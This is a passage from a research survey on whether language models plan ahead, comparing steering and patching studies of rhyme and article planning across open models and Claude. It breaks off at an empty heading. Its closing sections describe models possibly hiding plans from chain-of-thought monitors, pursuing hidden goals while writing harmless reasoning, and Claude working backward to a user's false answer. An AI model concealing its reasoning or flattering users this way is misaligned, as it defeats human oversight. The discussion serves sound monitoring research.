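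In another task, Gemma had to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. It began by writing "digits". A feature active just before this already encoded "sort", which the model wrote two tokens later. Suppressing that feature made the model start with a variable called "max_num" instead and write a function that never sorted the digits.

Nainani and colleagues applied their method to 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model had solved, but could label only 24 of them, the ones on which they compared it with the base model. They excluded cases where the planned token already appeared in the prompt or where steering produced nonsense, such as "the" repeated over and over, which is not evidence for or against a plan. They found no clear rule for when the model plans, and it could switch between planning and improvising within a single task.

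### Plans for the wrong token

The base version of Gemma failed only on tasks for which the tuned model had planned, and its circuits suggest why. In a task about tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), the tuned model planned for a "2" in the correct formula. The base model had features for the same "2", but also for a minus sign from a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula.

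On the largest-number task, the base model aimed for "max" and never sorted the digits. The researchers could not uncover a competing correct plan in it. Suppressing the tuned model's plan made that model give the same wrong answer as the base model.

An inconsistency in the paper makes its evidence on tetrahedral numbers less clear. The main text gives "2" as the planned token, but the record of the intervention lists "1", which was already in the prompt. Under the paper's own rules, a token that appears in the prompt can't count as planned.

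### What the circuits can miss

As with Claude, researchers can't see a plan if the dictionary has no feature for it, so negative results are hard to interpret. Qwen-3 may have few planning features for Spanish nouns, or its transcoders may have failed to learn them. Nainani and colleagues also applied autoencoders trained on the base model to the tuned model, which the autoencoders may fit less well.

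Jacopin used six open transcoders on four small models to try to make a chosen rhyme word more likely. The largest increase ranged from about fourfold to ten-millionfold, depending on the model and transcoder. Jacopin attributes this range to the transcoders, but the two groups of transcoders covered different models, so the experiment can't fully separate the transcoders' effect from the models'. The effect of feature choice is clearer, because replacing one added feature while keeping the same model and transcoder raised the increase from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold. Even then, the word's probability reached only 0.9%.

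Simple errors can also produce false evidence of planning. An earlier version of Jacopin's code read features from the wrong point in each layer and showed rhyme features as active just before the rhyme. At the correct point, their activation was exactly zero.

Hanna and Ameisen change whole groups of features, selected by rule, so their results depend less on any single feature. But Qwen-3 represents a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant, and the researchers estimate that their rule finds only a moderate share of these. If it missed many, their steering may have been too weak to reveal all the planning. People also chose the labels in the graphs and judged whether a phrase suited its target. Nainani and colleagues use an automatic criterion, but some features passed it even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted most was the later token and the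 other nine were unrelated to the task.

Researchers may be able to trace planning without feature dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through a model's own neurons, using sentences that begin "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb should be "have", not "has". The circuit includes neurons with recognisable roles, such as one that responds before forms of "be" in several languages. However, the subject comes before the verb in these sentences, so the model doesn't have to look ahead. Tracing "an accountant" through Qwen-3's neurons would show whether the model's planning features depend on the transcoders used to find them.

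## Steering and patching the planned rhyme

Maar and colleagues looked for planning by changing hidden states directly, without feature dictionaries, as did Ma and Rui. Together they tested open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile. Maar and colleagues found planning in every model they tested, while Ma and Rui found only one model that stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it from there.

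### Turning one rhyme into another

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, to check the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku using much simpler tools. The computing cost only $600 to $800, according to their project page on Manifund, a site where donors fund research.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", which made 1,050 lines. The researchers used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from rhyme A to rhyme B at a given layer and token, they used the vector

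s = 1.5 × (h̄_B − h̄_A),

where h̄_A is the average hidden state there over the training lines that end in rhyme A, and h̄_B is the same for rhyme B. Averaging removes most of what varies from line to line and keeps what lines with the same rhyme share. They added s at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line.

Gemma2 9B, for example, continued the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Each model wrote 50 continuations of each test line, or 1,000 per rhyme family. When steered, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which also rhymed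 worst before steering. For each model and pair of rhymes, the researchers used the layer and position where steering worked best, so these are best-case rates.

Jacopin repeated the procedure on a few models and doubts that the effects are comparable across them. Before scaling, the steering vector had a length of 4 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 11.5 in a 3-billion-parameter one and 116 in Gemma-2-2B, so using a multiplier of 1.5 in each model adds vectors of very different lengths. Steering also made the larger Llama model rhyme less and Gemma-2-2B rhyme more. These differences are a good reason not to rank models by how well steering works. They cast less doubt on the basic finding, because a multiplier of 1 moves the average state for rhyme A exactly onto the average for rhyme B, whatever the scale of a model's hidden states.

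Single words were harder to control than rhymes. When Maar and colleagues steered at the line break to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they could shift the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suspect that plans for particular words become common only in larger models. At the end of the first line, most of these models therefore seem to represent something closer to a sound than to a particular word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at that point.

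### Removing the first line and the last word

Steering at the end of the first line can change the rhyme even if the model improvises it rather than planning it, so Maar and colleagues used their regeneration test to check whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it.

One first line ended in "brick", and the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" as the second. In the test, the model received only "And stood for years, enduring every" and had to supply the next word. The score was how often that word belonged to the "-ick" rhyme family. Some "-ick" words would turn up by chance, so the researchers compared the score with the average rate for the other nine families. The score was above this baseline in all 23 models.

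That result alone doesn't require lookahead. A first line about darkness may end in "night", and a second line will often end in "light" just because it is on the same subject. The steered lines are a better test, because their first lines were written for a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written while steered towards rhyme B, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model complete them without steering. It produced rhyme B about as often as it had produced the original rhyme after unsteered lines. In Gemma-3-27B, the two rates were also close for individual rhyme families.

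Subject matter could still contribute to the effect, since lines ending in "-ight" may mention stars and darkness more often than lines ending in "-oat", and the steering vector would include that difference. But subject matter is unlikely to explain the whole effect across 20 pairs of rhymes.

The test provides little evidence of how early the model starts working towards its rhyme. "Bathed in a golden" strongly suggests "light", and a model could pass by writing the line without a plan until it chose "golden" to lead to "light". Maar and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with and without steering at each position in the second line. Steering changed more of the predictions in larger models, but the position of the first change depended much less on model size.

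### Answers that need "a" or "an"

The same researchers wrote 500 questions that could be answered with one of 20 nouns. They paired the nouns so that one took "an" and the other "a", such as "elephant" and "whale". Most of the questions had only one noun in the pair as a likely answer, but 140 fit both, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Two solved examples in the prompt got the model to answer with an article and a noun.

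Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" near the end of the question made "an" less common and "a" more common, and steering the other way did the opposite. This happened in all 23 models. Steering changed the noun less reliably. When a question pointed to one noun, steering towards the other noun produced it much less often than questions that pointed to it did. Steering worked better on neutral questions.

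Maar and colleagues count the change of article as backward planning. But the "elephant" questions all call for "an" and the "whale" questions all call for "a", so a vector that turns one noun into the other may also encode the article directly. The experiments on Qwen-3 are stronger evidence on this point, because Hanna and Ameisen checked that most of the noun features' influence passed through other features.

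A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B deals with the problem better. The model reads that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and has to complete "Now there" with "are 3". The researchers used a vector to steer it towards questions whose answer was 1. On this question, it then wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the answer instead of steering, the model never continued with "1", so the vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. This was a favourable example, though. Over all the test questions, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time and never from 1 to 3.

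### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

To see how a rhyme influences earlier words, Maar and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B at the line break, in layer 27. They looked for places in the second line where steering changed the next word. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model was more likely to continue with "every trick" when unsteered and with "sun and rain" when steered towards "-ain".

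Before converting its scores into probabilities, the model gave "sun" a score 2.6 lower than "every". Steering put "sun" 5.48 ahead. The researchers then switched the steering off and replaced the outputs of only two attention heads with their outputs from the steered run. "Sun" was now 4.61 ahead, so the two heads recovered

(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. On three other couplets, they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%.

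Both heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They do this throughout the second line but affect the prediction only at certain points, usually towards the end. The feedforward layers that follow turn the information into particular words. The circuit in Qwen-3 works similarly.

Four couplets are too few to show how often these heads matter, and the researchers picked positions where steering had a large effect. Still, the examples show that in the four steered lines, the first changed word came one to three words before the new rhyme. This is backward planning over a short phrase, much like the "in the night" phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found.

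### Why the position matters

Steering the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers. Steering the line break had a strong effect in only two of the sizes tested, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and tuned versions.

Changing the hidden state at the last word of a line is much like changing the prompt. Suppose the line ends in "fright" and a researcher makes the state at that word resemble the state for "fear". Every later pass can attend to the changed state, so a model that computes the rhyme only at the end of the next line can still rhyme with "fear" without planning ahead.

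A line break has no sound of its own. If changing the model's state there changes the rhyme, an earlier layer must have moved information about the rhyme to that position, and later passes must use it, even though they could still attend to "fright" in the first line. An effect at the line break is therefore better evidence of a stored plan than an effect at "fright". It doesn't prove that the model has chosen a word, because that information may only be a copy of the sound.

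Ma and Rui call a position a "planning site" if swapping the hidden state there redirects the rhyme. The last word is a planning site in most of the models they tested, so results at the line break are more informative.

### Readable in many models, used in one

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word from hidden states, using couplets whose second lines the models had written. The rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, and their probes on ordinary text had failed at that distance.

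On couplets, probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break did far better than probes within the second line, even though the second-line probes were closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, probes at the line break beat probes at the next token by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 38 at 27 billion. The line break had no clear advantage in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it did in the largest model of each family.

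To find out whether the models use this information, they patched hidden states between five pairs of prompts. The first lines in each pair differed only in their last words:

- doom and dread
- bliss and joy
- dark and night
- grief and pain
- fright and fear

The words in each pair have similar meanings, so a swapped state should change the rhyme without changing the subject much. Each prompt also supplied the first few words of the second line. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the model had to continue from "and hoped that". In one successful patch at the last word, it finished with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". Because both prompts fixed these words, a patch couldn't change the rhyme just by changing the first word of the line. The design also gives the rhyme less room to affect the wording, so it mainly tests forward planning.

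The table shows how often the line ended in the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui swapped the states at every layer, based on 20 completions for each of the five pairs.

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten models not in the table, swapping at the line break produced the other rhyme at most 7% of the time. The largest Qwen and Llama models evidently don't rely on the rhyme information that the probes detected there.

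When Ma and Rui swapped one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the rate peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because they tested only five prompt pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. It also accounts for the fact that 20 completions of the same prompt are not independent tests. Five pairs are still enough to distinguish the rate from the near-zero rates in the other models.

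They also repeated the comparison with steering vectors for ten rhymes, which takes much more data. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Steering at the line break had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the five pairs.

### The handover around layer 30

Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers. In the lower layers, swapping the state at the last word changes the rhyme, while swapping it at the line break has no effect. Around layer 30, this reverses. Ma and Rui call the change a handoff. The model probably holds the rhyme sound at the last word first, and attention then carries it to the line break, where later tokens read it. By the higher layers, a change at the last word therefore comes too late to affect the rhyme.

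The attention heads in layers 27 to 45 were ranked by how strongly the line break attended to the last word, to find the heads responsible. The top three gave it 95% to 99% of their attention. Replacing the output of any one head, or of the top three together, had no measurable effect, but replacing the output of the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time.

A stricter experiment isolated the route from the last word through the heads to the line break. Ma and Rui ran the original prompt with only the state at the last word replaced, and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then reran the original prompt, replacing only those heads' outputs with the saved ones. The line ended in the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. Patching 15 heads instead of five lowered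 the rate to 32%, so the effect doesn't simply grow with the size of the intervention.

The 90% figure is uncertain because its interval extends past 100%, and the researchers chose five heads after trying several numbers. But two of their results suggest that the five heads copy the sound of the rhyming word, "grab it", rather than work out a new word such as "rabbit". The heads attend mainly to the rhyming word, and replacing the feedforward outputs at the line break never changed the rhyme. Copying a sound requires only attention, but the feedforward layers would probably contribute if the model were working out a new word there. Gemma-3-27B may also encode some preference between words at the line break, since Maar and colleagues could partly steer it between "night" and "light".

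The model can also rhyme without attending to the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word, the line break or both. Rhyming got much worse only when they blocked both, although the words leading up to the rhyme favoured it most when both were available. The line break therefore seems to be the usual source of the rhyme in the higher layers, with the last word as a fallback.

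Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 models, so their result doesn't conflict with the effect that Maar and colleagues found at the line break in Gemma 2 9B. As another sign of a planning site in that model, Maar and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme. The feature is inactive after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is no more active at the line break after such a first line than on words with other rhymes.

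Size can't fully explain which models have a site, because Gemma2 9B has one and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Tokenization can't either. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma models keep them separate, yet Gemma-3-12B has no site. Something else in the models' design or training must account for the difference, and neither group has identified it.

### No planning site in Gemma-2-2B

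*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported a planning site in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, the effective position was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and the line break had no effect.

In Jacopin's later stress test, the models wrote a whole line after the intervention. Adding a feature for "around" at the line break made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines by Gemma-2-2B, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word and still has the rhyme the poem required.

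The feature might have been the wrong one for changing a plan, so Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The model ended its line in the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The two poems' states differed, so the line break contained some information about how the previous line ended, but this information had no visible effect on the rhyme.

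Jacopin's experiment is the closest equivalent of Ma and Rui's in a smaller model. Jacopin could run it only on Gemma-2-2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely for any change to show. The result is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B has no planning site at the line break, but it doesn't rule out that the model starts preparing for the rhyme later in the line.

### The same couplet under four tests

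Published studies seem to disagree about whether open models plan their rhymes. The table shows what each study's test would involve for Claude's carrot couplet. Of the four groups, only Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to a model, while the others used their own couplets.

| Researchers | What they change or remove | What counts as planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Remove the first line and "rabbit" | The model still rhymes with "grab it" more often than chance | Planning in all 23 models |
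| Hanna and Ameisen | Steer "grab it" towards the sound of "night" and have the model write a new line | The new wording makes a "night" rhyme easier than the old wording does | Little backward planning in Qwen-3 |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppress features for "rabbit" before the model writes it | The next word and a later word change, and "rabbit" disappears | Improvisation in Gemma-2-2B |
| Ma and Rui | Replace the line-break state with one from a line ending in "fright" | The second line rhymes with "fright" | A planning site in Gemma-3-27B only |

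A model could write "His hunger was" before selecting a rhyme, then attend to "grab it", select "rabbit" and write "like a starving" to lead up to it. This model would pass the regeneration test if "like a starving" made "rabbit" even slightly more likely than chance. It would fail Ma and Rui's test because it gets the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line, not from the line break. It could easily fail Hanna and Ameisen's test too, because of how they ran it. Three groups could therefore get accurate results from the same model and still disagree about whether it plans.

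Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues accept a rhyme sound as a plan and count any better-than-chance influence on the wording. Nainani and colleagues require a feature for the exact later token. A model that had settled on the sound of "grab it", but not on a word such as "rabbit" or "habit", would be planning only by the first standard. The difference matters for Gemma-2-2B because its circuit for "habit" included features for sounds. Ma and Rui ask where the model stores its rhyme, which leaves open whether the rhyme affects the words before it.

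The conflicting results on Qwen-3 are mostly due to method, since Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both tested models from that family. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued to steer towards the new rhyme while the model produced the last word. This gave the model a strong cue for the rhyme regardless of the wording it received, so a small effect of the wording would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the wording as the only cue. Their test can detect much weaker backward planning, but a positive result may mean only that the last few words fit the rhyme.

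The two results, "planning in every model" and "little backward planning", describe nearly the same behaviour if Qwen-3 adjusts a short phrase to fit its rhyme and rarely plans a whole line. The Qwen-3 circuits also suggest this, because most of them retrieve the rhyme about halfway through the second line.

The models themselves differ in whether they use the line break. Steering and patching gave the same result for every model that both groups tested, with an effect in Gemma-3-27B but not in the Qwen or Llama models. The conclusion that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhyme is based on one couplet, which is weak evidence on its own. Jacopin's much larger patching experiment supports part of that conclusion, because a model that chose its rhyme at the start of the line would probably store useful information at the line break.

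A small change to the regeneration test could show how early in the line the planned rhyme starts to affect word choice. Researchers could remove the last two words of a steered line before asking the model to finish it, then the last three, and so on. If the new rhyme fell to its chance rate as soon as "golden" was removed from "bathed in a golden light", the model would have planned only a phrase. If the rhyme stayed more common than chance even when only "Soaring above" remained, the plan would have shaped the line almost from its beginning.

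## Learned lookahead or goal-directed planning

Some models store information about a later word, and in some cases that information affects the words they write before it. Planning usually also involves comparing options, switching to another when one is unavailable, and looking further ahead when the task is longer.

### What planning requires beyond a target

Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in general as reasoning about which actions to take and in what order to reach a goal. They point out that most research on language models has looked for the goal and not the reasoning. Their own two conditions come closer to requiring reasoning, because the target must shape the words that lead up to it, but a model can meet both without considering any alternative. The same is true of the definition Maar and colleagues use. Nainani and colleagues describe planning as "intentional processes" that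 guide text towards a goal, but their test also requires only a stored token that influences earlier tokens.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition from automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to find sequences of actions. Under this definition, planning requires knowledge of which actions are available, what each one needs and what each one changes. It also requires combining those actions into a sequence that works when someone carries it out, even if the steps interfere with each other. A list of sensible things to do before a wedding isn't yet a plan by this standard, because two of them may need the same room at the same time.

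Kambhampati and colleagues' definition is based on whether the finished plan works, while Hanna and Ameisen's is based on what caused the text. A model could produce a working plan by recalling it from its training data, without meeting Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. A model that stored "rabbit" and wrote a line towards it would meet those conditions even if the line was clumsy.

The stricter definition suggests four requirements beyond a stored target. The table shows what each would mean for the carrot couplet.

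| Requirement | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Comparing candidates by their consequences | The model estimates how lines ending in "rabbit" and "habit" would turn out, and picks the better one |
| Adjusting the means | If something blocks "like a starving", the model finds another way to reach "rabbit" |
| Shared machinery | Some of the parts that plan the rhyme also plan "an accountant" |
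| A horizon that grows with need | The model looks further ahead when the line is longer or the rhyme is harder to reach |

Comparing candidates is a form of search. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) reserves "principled reasoning" for work that often involves hard search or inference, and excludes correct answers that come from memory or pattern-finding. Planning also requires adjusting the means to a goal, because a plan must still work when its steps interfere with one another.

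A system that plans, rather than relying on a collection of habits, uses the same mechanism for different problems. A standard planning program works just as well if every object and action gets a meaningless new name. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems with ordinary names, but only 1 of 600 with disguised ones. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that such models retrieve approximate plans instead of constructing them. These results concern written plans and predate reasoning models, so they are weak evidence about what current systems can do. Renaming is still a good test of whether an ability is general.

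### Candidates held together

One piece of evidence for planning is that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model would need something like this to compare candidate line endings. It would also need information about what each candidate would lead to, such as how well a line ending in "habit" would read, but no experiment has found such information.

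"Rabbit" and "habit" could both be active just because the first line suggests them. "Grab it" supplies the sound, the carrot suggests "rabbit", and "had to" suggests "habit". If the model simply produces the word with the stronger association, suppressing "rabbit" will produce "habit" even if the model never compared the two. The same doubt applies to the path-finding models whose hidden states held information about a second correct route.

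The lack of evidence for comparison is only weak evidence against it, though, because researchers have mostly looked for features that represent single words or sounds. Nainani and colleagues, for example, keep only features that promote a particular later token, so they would discard a feature that rated a whole line. A comparison spread over hundreds of features would be even harder to recognise.

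### New targets and blocked routes

When researchers added "green" at the line break, Claude wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although nothing in the poem called for the word. Without this change, it chose "like" partly because it planned to end the line with "rabbit". These are the best signs of flexibility, because a fixed habit of following "carrot" with "rabbit" could not produce a line ending in "green".

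But these experiments changed only the target. To test whether a model adjusts how it reaches a target, researchers would have to keep the target the same and block the usual route to it. Hanna and Ameisen came close when they supplied "a" where the planned noun was "accountant", which takes "an". If "accountant" were still the target, the model could write "a trained accountant", so counting such detours would be a simple test.

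In their counting task, the larger models did nearly the opposite, often failing to give the correct number when it didn't agree with a supplied "is". This suggests that the models were fitting each word to its neighbours more than keeping to a goal. The result isn't decisive, because "there is 3" is improbable text and training had rewarded the models for writing probable text.

### Separate circuits with a similar shape

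The strongest evidence that lookahead is narrow is that different tasks use different mechanisms. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry a rhyme into the second line contribute little when the model answers questions, where a different head, in layer 39, seems particularly important. Hanna and Ameisen also found distinct mechanisms for choosing "an" before "accountant" and for planning couplets. They conclude that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than one unified mechanism. Which abilities a model acquires depends on its size, the difficulty of the task, and how much the task matters for reducing the training loss. A small model may learn to choose "an" correctly but not to plan couplets, because articles are far more common and it lacks the capacity for both.

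Maar and colleagues nevertheless call implicit planning "a general mechanism", because steering worked on both rhymes and answers. The disagreement is largely about what "general" means. Maar and colleagues acknowledge that the two circuits have a similar shape but differ in detail. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe a recurring pattern, in which features for the planned word activate later features that adjust the text leading up to that word. But the pattern could recur without the tasks sharing a circuit, since training could have built the same kind of circuit separately for each task where it helped.

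The uneven progress with model size is weaker evidence for separate circuits, because a single general planner would also fail on tasks where the rest of the model didn't supply a target. The mid-sized Qwen-3 models seem to fail this way, since they have a working connection from the noun to "an" but often don't activate the noun. Gemma-2-2B's switching between planning and improvisation is just as ambiguous, since a general planner might work only when a task needed it.

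A general planner could still have specialized parts for sounds and grammar, but it would use the same procedure to weigh and revise options in every task. None of the circuits traced so far contains such a procedure.

### How the horizon responds to harder problems

Path-finding puzzles provide some evidence that models can look further ahead than their training required. Xu and colleagues point out that a longer path requires no new strategy, only another round of the same lookup. Models trained on five-step paths solved some puzzles with paths of up to eight steps, so they extended their lookahead when necessary, but only by a few steps.

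There is less evidence of planning in written reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* used the hidden states at the start of a chain of thought to predict the chain's length. On tasks such as CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, the results suggested that the model had no precise overall plan at that point. Even an accurate prediction may not be evidence of planning. On Parity, for example, the length of the reasoning usually depends on the length of the input, which is already available from the prompt.

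The planning horizon grows much more clearly when models can write out their reasoning. *LexiCon* (2025) is a set of planning problems with added constraints on how to reach the goal. Reasoning models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, wrote more when the best plan was longer, while models without written reasoning typically failed on problems with more than one constraint. Even the reasoning models mostly failed on problems with ten constraints.

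### The constant-time argument

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning by itself. Their example is asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, which means that a program can eventually confirm every theorem that follows, but no program can always tell when one doesn't. A search for a proof may therefore run for any length of time, but a language model takes the same time to produce a yes-or-no answer whether the proof is short, long or non-existent.

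They anticipate the objection that the model could write out its steps, and answer that doing so changes the prompt or the training. Their argument is therefore about what a model can do without writing out its steps, as Maar and colleagues also note.

As the text grows, the number of operations that a forward pass must do one after another stays nearly constant. The pass is not quite "constant time", because attention has more positions to read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) shows how to count the sequential operations. It breaks a network into simple operations on one or two numbers and finds the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers takes a chain of two, because a computer can add both pairs at once and then add the results. A tiny network with one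 input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a chain of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For Gemma 3 27B reading T tokens, they calculate that the chain has at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

operations. Going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises this limit from 11,522 to 11,662. The text is 128 times longer, but the limit rises by only about 1%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass. Their argument uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can solve these planning problems in general.

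### Why a fixed limit still allows some planning

These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they rule out arbitrarily large plans but not small ones. A chess program that always looks exactly three moves ahead can compare moves by their consequences and respond to whatever its opponent does. It meets every requirement except the ability to look further ahead when a problem needs it.

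The argument from the logic example would also wrongly imply that mathematicians can't reason, because anyone who has to answer such questions by a fixed deadline will sometimes be unable to tell whether a proof exists.

Maar and colleagues reply that language models could plan in a simpler, heuristic way. People are generally poor planners, yet they plan ahead when they speak. Earlier poetry programs also produced rhyme and rhythm with fairly simple tools, so choosing a rhyme for the next line may need little planning capacity. This is a good answer to the claim that models can't plan at all. But on this account their plans are limited, and the argument doesn't show that models compare candidates.

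### What stored states add

A standard transformer can only partly escape the limit by storing half a plan at one token and continuing it at the next, because information moves up a layer whenever it moves to a later token. In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme reaches the line break about halfway up the network, so later passes that read it there have only about half their layers left to use it.

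After the last layer, information can return to the first layer only as a written token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the chain of unwritten steps can be no longer during an entire stretch of written reasoning than in a single pass over the full text.

Stored states let a model accumulate work done in parallel. Hundreds of positions can each compute something, and a later position can combine the results. This may be why filler text helped Gemini 3 Pro chain facts together, although the filler did not allow a longer sequence of steps.

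Ordinary words can carry a plan forward too. Once the model has written "like", every later pass can use the comparison it has begun, starting from the first layer. A model can therefore work towards a rhyme through many small decisions, none of which requires it to plan the whole line. A reader can see all of these words but may not recognise them as steps towards "rabbit".

Other designs relax the limit. In a recurrent network, which passes information from token to token within the same layer, the chain can grow with the length of the text. If a model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of outputting a token, the chain grows by the depth of a full pass each time. The constant-time argument would be much weaker for these models.

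### A target by association and a short step back

Most of these findings fit an intermediate view, in which the model uses associations learned from text to pick a target, then takes a short backward step to fit the nearby words to it. Hanna and Ameisen describe roughly this pattern. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend a system in which a language model proposes plans and separate programs check them. On the intermediate view, the model has only the part that proposes.

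This would explain why several candidates are active at once, why circuits differ between tasks, and why most of the adjustments in open models affect only a few words. The lines Claude rebuilt around "green" are harder to explain if the word shaped them from the beginning rather than only in the last phrase.

The intermediate view has two alternatives. One is that models have learned phrases such as "in the night" as units, so a feature for "night" merely starts a familiar phrase. The other is that models do full goal-directed planning, evaluating where each candidate would lead. A two-part experiment on the carrot couplet could distinguish the three views.

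In the first part, the prompt would define an invented word, such as "zabbit" for a small vegetable cart. Researchers would then add the model's representation of "zabbit" at the line break. No stock phrase ends in this word, so a model that relied on learned phrases should not adapt the text before it. If the model instead wrote a line about wheeling or loading something, the backward step would have to be more general than a memorised phrase.

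In the second part, the prompt would forbid comparisons. This rule doesn't mention rabbits, but it blocks "like a starving rabbit" and leaves "His hunger was a powerful habit" available. A model that compared whole continuations should favour "habit" more strongly at the line break, before writing the next line. On the intermediate view, the balance between the two words at the line break should stay the same, and the rule should matter only as the model neared the end of the line.

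The researchers would need a control rule, such as a ban on colour words, and many couplets in which different rules blocked different routes. They could also copy the line-break state from the run with the rule into a run without it. If more lines then ended in "habit", the model would have stored the result of the comparison and used it. The experiment would suit Claude 3.5 Haiku better than Gemma-3-27B, which seems to store mainly a sound at the line break.

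### Plans that never reach the page

How far ahead models plan within a forward pass matters for safety because developers read models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour. Someone who reads only the text would miss a plan that exists only in the model's hidden states. Nainani and colleagues are also concerned that hidden planning could let models pursue unintended goals or conceal their reasoning.

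If models can plan only a short way ahead internally, they should find it hard to carry out a complicated scheme without writing some of it down. Xu and colleagues say their results support monitoring models' written reasoning for this reason, provided similar limits hold beyond path-finding. A model that could weigh long courses of action without writing them down would be much more dangerous, because it could choose a harmful one and write only harmless reasoning.

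Even if a model plans only a short way ahead, its written reasoning can be misleading. When Claude worked backward from a user's suggested answer to a false value for a cosine, the only hidden step was a division. Under the intermediate view, the complexity of hidden plans is limited, but the written reasoning still may not show how the model reached its answer.

A model could also act towards a hidden goal without storing a plan. If training has given it a consistent tendency, each pass may produce the next suitable step from the text so far alone. Tests for a stored plan would not detect this tendency.

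Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong latent planning could be concerning, because researchers have so far caught scheming models by reading their chains of thought. They observed little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and even the largest rarely planned several tokens ahead. But the ability seems to improve with scale, so they think it should be monitored as models grow.

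They also suggest a way to look for hidden goals that don't lead to one telltale word. Researchers could find the direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and trace which features led to it. Few researchers have tried this, and the lack of open transcoders for large models makes it difficult.

### Unwritten reasoning in 2026 models

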